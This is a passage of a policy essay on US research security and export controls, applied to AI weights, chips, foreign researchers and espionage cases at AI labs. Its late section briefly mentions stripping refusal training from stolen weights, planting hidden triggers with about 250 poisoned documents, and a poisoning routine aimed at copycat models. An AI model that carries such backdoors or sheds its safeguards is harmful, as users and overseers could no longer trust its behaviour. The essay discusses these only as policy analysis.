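No president created the Science and Security Commission. In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress directed the National Academies to set up the nearest substitute, a roundtable. According to the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), the roundtable met 14 times between November 2020 and May 2024, including regional meetings with researchers, national laboratories and companies. It held a final workshop in July 2024 and closed at the end of its four-year term.

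The roundtable brought together roughly the people that Gansler and Gast's committee had in mind. But it lacked the place under the national security adviser, the mandate to review export and visa policy, and the permanence that would have made the commission matter. It was a discussion forum and did not write consensus reports, according to CNI's *National Academies Science, Technology and Security Roundtable Capstone Workshop Recordings*. The headline of AAU's *National Academies Report Says U.S. Must Prioritize Research Security, Scientific Openness* is therefore a little misleading, since the document it refers to records what speakers said at a workshop. Meanwhile, universities kept responding to rules after agencies had drafted them, as they did in 2016 and 2025, a practice the commission was supposed to end.

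### Dual-use biology

The 2007 report left open who should decide whether to publish a dangerous result. The question became urgent in December 2011, when the government's biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full. That month, the government issued an oversight policy covering seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. The policy roughly matched Recommendation 8, except that it did not include coordination with other countries.

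### From terrorists to China

By 2018 China had replaced terrorism as the main reason for controls on universities.

The Justice Department announced its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. But many of the academic cases concerned scientists who had not told funders about Chinese jobs or grants. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao (2021) counted 77 cases, 19 of which included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Of 148 defendants, 130 were of Chinese heritage. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his paid work for a university in Wuhan. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It conceded that the initiative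 had fed a perception of bias, but said it would continue to pursue Chinese espionage.

In Proclamation 10043 (2020), President Donald Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its policy of using civilian science for the armed forces. The proclamation applies controls at the border, as the 2007 committee preferred, but officials judge applicants largely by where they have studied or worked. They can refuse a student from a listed university regardless of what that student has done. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (2021), Remco Zwetsloot, Emily Weinstein and Ryan Fedasiuk estimated that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 people a year.

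National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) followed in January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term. It directed agencies to make researchers disclose foreign jobs, funding and affiliations, and to require a research security programme at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded research projects. It also required universities to report to the NSF gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from China and a few other countries.

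These measures regulate who may take part in research, who may fund it and what people must declare, but not what scientists may publish. NSDD-189 can therefore stay in force unchanged while the conditions for doing open research become steadily stricter. Disclosure is the easiest measure to defend, because it does not restrict the research itself and helps universities spot conflicts of interest. But prosecutors treated faulty paperwork as a sign of spying.

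### Visas in 2025 and 2026

Recommendation 7, on letting scientists stay longer, had some early success. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security allowed foreign graduates in science and engineering to work for an extra 17 months after their degrees, and in 2016 it extended this to 24 months.

Student visa policy changed sharply in 2025. In May the State Department paused new student visa interviews for about three weeks, and when it resumed them it required applicants to make their social media accounts public. Also in May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. By August Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. That month the Department of Homeland Security proposed admitting students for a fixed period of up to four years instead of for as long as they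 remain enrolled. Many doctorates take longer than four years, and Recommendation 6 was that visas should last as long as the course.

In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, initially for 12 months. The H-1B is the main work visa for people with degrees. Universities are exempt from its annual cap but had no general exemption from the payment, which is more than many postdoctoral researchers earn in a year. From January 2026, a further proclamation fully or partly barred nationals of 39 countries, in most cases including students. These measures affect laboratories, but they had several purposes, such as protecting American wages and enforcing immigration law, so not all of them should be counted as research security.

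### The August 2026 strategy

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which the CHIPS and Science Act required, devotes one of its four parts to protecting research and technology. It accuses some foreign governments of exploiting open research environments to avoid the costs of doing research themselves. It credits NSPM-33 with protecting research while "underscoring the imperative to maintain an open environment", and claims that American research "remains open and is more secure" as a result, but offers no measurement of openness or security.

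The strategy does not mention NSDD-189. The omission doesn't repeal the directive, but a strategy on this subject would have been the natural place to reaffirm it. The part on protection mentions "fundamental research" only in a plan to keep funding for it from going to high-risk entities, including companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The White House also wants to track direct and indirect recipients of federal money, vet proposals automatically and, "where appropriate", monitor funded projects continuously.

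Other parts of the strategy closely resemble the 2007 report. The White House wants to remove outdated export controls, attract top foreign talent and write one standard set of security forms. It goes further than the committee did by promising to roll back overclassification. The promise on talent is hard to reconcile with a $100,000 visa payment.

### Costs, thefts and predictions

Since 2007, researchers have measured some of what restrictions cost, mostly for the years after 2016.

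*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie, Xihong Lin, Ju Li and colleagues, 2023) used the addresses on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to China rose from 48 to 67 percent. The paper also reported a survey of 1,304 Chinese-American academics, taken in the winter of 2021-22, in which 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving. The survey probably overstates the fear, since worried people have more reason to answer. China's growing universities would also have drawn some of the departing scientists back anyway.

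A comparison group helps with that problem. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, studied more than 113,000 US life scientists between 2010 and 2021. After the NIH began investigating grantees' undisclosed foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The gap was clearer when the researchers took the impact of the papers into account. The pandemic may explain part of the gap in 2020 and 2021, because it disrupted work with China especially badly.

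*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2024) found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter a US doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019, and that more of them went to other English-speaking countries. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent. Scientists in China cited American work less, but their average productivity did not fall.

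This is decent evidence for the "double penalty" that the 2007 committee predicted from losing scientists to competitors. It also supports the committee's warning that American restrictions would slow American scientists more than foreign ones. The effects are modest, though, and a government might reasonably accept a fall of a few percent to prevent a serious military loss.

Some research has been stolen or improperly shared. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data from an Air Force drone project. In 2018 the Justice Department charged nine Iranians with hacking 144 American universities and victims abroad and stealing more than 31 terabytes of data. A Senate investigation in 2019 described a postdoctoral researcher who downloaded more than 30,000 files from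 a national laboratory before returning to China. University leaders acknowledge the problem. Ronald Daniels, the president of Johns Hopkins, said in the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020) that intellectual property was being stolen in some key areas, "and we're not naïve about that".

These cases are stronger than anything officials could describe publicly in 2006, and in hindsight the committee seems to have been too quick to doubt the threat from other governments. But the cases don't support every control equally. Roth was an American citizen working under a military contract with explicit restrictions, so existing rules already covered what he did. Visa policy can't stop a hacker working from Tehran. The case of the postdoctoral researcher is the best argument for monitoring people after they arrive. There are now estimates of the costs of restriction but not of its benefits,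 because nobody has put a credible total on what universities have lost.

The committee's least accurate forecast was that visas would need little more than continued attention. The Institute of International Education's *Fall 2025 Snapshot* reported that the number of new foreign students at American institutions fell 17 percent in autumn 2025.

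## Applying the precedent to AI research, 2019 to 2026

Writers on AI policy have made little use of the 2007 report. Those who want an American precedent for scientific openness usually cite NSDD-189, and no well-known work on AI appears to rely on the report's arguments. The report's most usable idea for AI is the test in Recommendation 4, which would concentrate export controls on technology that is truly unique, critical to the military and unavailable elsewhere.

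### The test applied to papers, models and people

A published AI paper fails the test, because anyone can read it. An unpublished manuscript is harder to judge, since it may be some months before anyone else has its contents. *Attention Is All You Need*, published by a team at Google in 2017, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Its main results were on translating English into German and French, and an official applying the test that year would have had no reason to call it militarily critical. A rule broad enough to cover it would have covered much of the field. Papers that give a working method for a specific attack are more like the pathogen papers of 2005, and the committee never settled what to do about those.

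Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. After release, the model is as hard to control as a paper, and copies survive even if the developer withdraws it. Before release, whether a control would work depends on what other models are available. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release strong open-weight models, so an American ban on a model of similar ability would keep nothing from China and would send users to the Chinese ones. But an American model well ahead of every open one could pass the whole test until its release and would then fail it, so any control would have to be in place before release.

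The unreleased weights of a leading model come closest to passing the test for control. Whoever copies them can run the model without repeating the research, and can remove much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Several American companies have models of similar ability, but the Corson panel's version of the test still allowed control if the other sources were friendly and equally careful. If foreign developers are some months behind, a control is worth having only for those months, and even the annual list reviews that Augustine's committee proposed would be too slow to remove it in time.

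The know-how for training such a model may be worth more than the weights, because it produces the next model. It includes knowing which experiments failed, how to prepare the data and how to rescue an unstable training run. Some of this is unavailable elsewhere, though it spreads whenever a researcher changes employer, and Chinese companies have built up plenty of their own. Officials would struggle to describe it on a control list, and controlling it means controlling people. The Corson panel worried about visitors learning skills from their hosts, but at an AI company the foreign researcher has often invented the technique, so the company can't withhold it from them.

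### Decisions about publication and release

AI developers have mostly made these decisions themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing prose, and withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built their own version, using computing they valued at about $50,000. The delay gave researchers some time to study the risks, but it could not have kept the technology from a determined government.

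Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers should be careful about copying the disclosure habits of computer security. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because the developer can write a patch and send it to every user. But many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions, and a patch can't stop the public from believing a convincing fake. Disclosure may therefore help attackers more in AI than in software. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask what attackers would have learned anyway, which is close to the committee's test of availability, and also whether a fix exists and how fast it can spread. The committee didn't ask about fixes, which would have helped in judging a dangerous result that nobody else yet has.

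In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Because software flaws can be patched, this head start had some value for defenders. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

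The government became more directly involved that month, with an executive order on AI security and a Commerce Department notice of June 12. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) describes the notice as requiring a licence to release either of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including people inside the United States. By the 2007 committee's standards, the notice was precise about the technology, since it named two products instead of a whole field, but very broad about people. Under the ordinary deemed export rules, a Canadian may use equipment that a Chinese citizen needs a licence for, but the notice did not distinguish between nationalities in this way.

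### Export rules for models and chips

The export rules generally don't cover published technology and software, including models whose weights anyone can download, but they do cover unpublished weights. A company that doesn't intend to publish its weights can't use the fundamental research exclusion, just as a university loses the exclusion when it gives a sponsor the right to veto its papers. A developer that keeps its weights secret for safety reasons therefore faces more regulation than one that publishes them.

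A company subject to the rules needs a licence only in some cases, depending mainly on whether the Commerce Control List has an entry for the item. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added an entry for model weights, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some models. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. This exemption applied the committee's availability test and would have loosened the control automatically as open models improved.

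Nobody found out how well it worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for weights, on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The new rule tightened the controls on chips at the same time. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in a third country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12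 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators must count linked data centres together. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Chips suit the committee's test better than papers or skills do, because few companies can make the best ones, training a leading model takes thousands of them, and an inspector can count them. The committee's worry about exports still applies, though, because export controls give foreign chipmakers a protected market. Lohn (2026), testifying to a commission that advises Congress on China, said that Beijing was itself restricting purchases of American chips. If so, American companies might have lost some of those sales even without export controls.

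### Whether foreign employees need a licence

The question affects a large part of the workforce. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, reported in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) that most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and that immigrants had founded two-thirds of the top AI startups. An older count by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, gives more detail on where researchers come from, based on papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The figures cover academics as well as company staff, and nobody publishes a count of the foreigners who have access to a leading company's model weights.

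If a Chinese citizen on a work visa opens a file of unreleased weights at an AI company in San Francisco, whether the deemed export rule restricts her access depends on how the law classifies the file. The rule would stop applying to her if she became a permanent resident, because it treats permanent residents like citizens.

The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Model weights don't fit clearly into either group. They are a bit like object code because people can't read them as instructions, but the deleted entry 4E091 had classed them as technology. Even if they are technology, the Control List no longer has an entry for them as such, and a company can generally share unlisted technology with foreign staff without a licence. A model built for a weapon or another listed purpose might still fall under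 a different entry.

The Commerce Department can also require a licence for a particular item by notice, as it did in June for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If that notice is still in force in December 2026, the engineer needs a licence for those two models, but she does not need one for most companies and most models. Ordinary know-how about training language models is not on the list either, so she can normally attend the meetings where her colleagues discuss it.

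A university may need a licence before a Chinese student takes apart a listed fermenter, while an AI company usually needs none before a Chinese engineer handles the weights of one of the world's most capable models. Someone worried about espionage will see this as a gap in the rules. The 2007 committee would probably have seen it as evidence that the list badly needed the review it had asked for. Both criticisms can be true.

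### Espionage and vetting

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). AI companies have started hiring from the intelligence agencies, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence on such threats, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in that view, but there are also criminal cases.

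In 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on four counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding was secretly working for two technology companies in China at the time of the alleged thefts.

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI, on October 9, 2026. Officials accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and he has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI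 says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

A judge granted the former OpenAI engineer $1 million bail in late November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that prosecutors want him back in custody because they think his Saudi ties give him a reason to flee, and that they were due to argue this in court on December 3. The trial is set for January 20, 2027.

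Cases like these make some people want to keep foreigners, or at least Chinese citizens, away from leading models altogether. Their argument has merit because vetting looks for people who are already disloyal, while a government can put pressure on a loyal person through relatives at home, even years after the background check. Lohn testified that the Chinese Communist Party had used coercion as well as rewards to bring AI researchers to China. A single mistake could let an employee walk away with a finished model. Nationality is a crude sign of risk, but it is quick to check and hard to fake.

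Khawam and Schnabel propose risk-based vetting of personnel instead, so that American companies can keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. The main argument against exclusion is that, if most of the country's AI specialists with doctorates are foreign-born, barring those who are not yet citizens or permanent residents would immediately hurt American companies. Many of the people they lost would go to work for competitors. Exclusion would also miss many security risks. Roth, who was convicted over the Air Force drone data, was an American. If the accusations against Alfozan are true, a ban on Chinese staff would not have stopped him, because Saudi Arabia is a US partner.

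Vetting can become guesswork, a problem universities raised when Augustine's committee proposed assessing people's "probable loyalties". A company that vets by risk could end up guessing too, and Chinese employees could fail more often for reasons nobody can explain to them. Relying less on judgments of character would be safer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommended, among other measures, keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. These limits apply to employees of every nationality and also make the weights harder for outside hackers to steal. They do little to protect know-how, so there is still a case for vetting the people who have the most of it.

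### Where the comparison weakens

The 2007 committee was defending work that scientists wanted to publish. Leading AI companies keep most of their best work to themselves, which puts it outside NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research. Classification, the directive's preferred tool, usually can't be applied to a private company's model either, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, commissioned or controls. Officials who want to restrict such a model are therefore likely to use export controls, as they did in June 2026. The committee's case for openness is also weaker here, because a company that already keeps its weights secret loses little science when the government tells it to guard them. The 2007 report applies almost unchanged to a university AI laboratory that publishes its results.

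Weights also leak differently from the science the committee had in mind. Under NSDD-189, the US government accepted some leakage to keep research open. A visiting scientist picks up know-how slowly and incompletely, and a reader of a paper still has to make the idea work, but someone who copies a file of weights gets the whole model.

On the other hand, an AI company can protect model weights better than a university can police a laboratory, because it owns the servers, can log every attempt to open the weights and can block large transfers. The committee's principle of screening people at the border and then treating them all alike made sense partly because campuses, unlike AI companies, had no good alternative.

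The adversary has also changed. The committee wrote largely with terrorists in mind, whereas China has strong AI researchers, intelligence services that could try to steal a model, and data centres to run it. China also needs a stolen model less than a terrorist group would, because it can build something similar before long. Open release may therefore matter most for small groups that could never train a model, while theft is mainly a problem of rival states.

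Even a state capable of stealing American AI has reasons to hesitate, because it can't easily be sure what else is in the weights. Lohn called China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed", citing studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Leaked Anthropic code also contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

### Where it holds

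The committee predicted a "double penalty" from driving scientists away, and that prediction applies at least as strongly to AI. Lohn, whose testimony was largely about how China acquires American technology, said that China's recruitment drive had benefited from US policies that repelled foreign talent. This is more persuasive than the same complaint from a university president, who has an interest in enrolling foreign students, because Lohn was describing a security threat.

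Strong research abroad also limits what American secrecy can achieve in AI, as it did in biology in 2007. If an American company withholds a technique, a group in Beijing or London may publish it within the year. The delay can still be valuable, since AI now moves so fast that a few months may decide who first has a dangerous ability. But a government that plans on permanent secrecy will restrict a lot of research for little benefit.

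Of the committee's complaints, the one about vague categories is still the most relevant. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months while the government said it would not enforce it, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts were still valid. The rule that replaced it is better in one respect, because it defines "significant" computing power with a number, and no agency defined "sensitive" that precisely. But Morrison Foerster considers some of the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre projects contestable. The new rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The 2007 committee had wanted a permanent commission, co-chaired by the national security adviser and the director of the White House science office, so that officials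 would hear from researchers and companies before drafting such rules.
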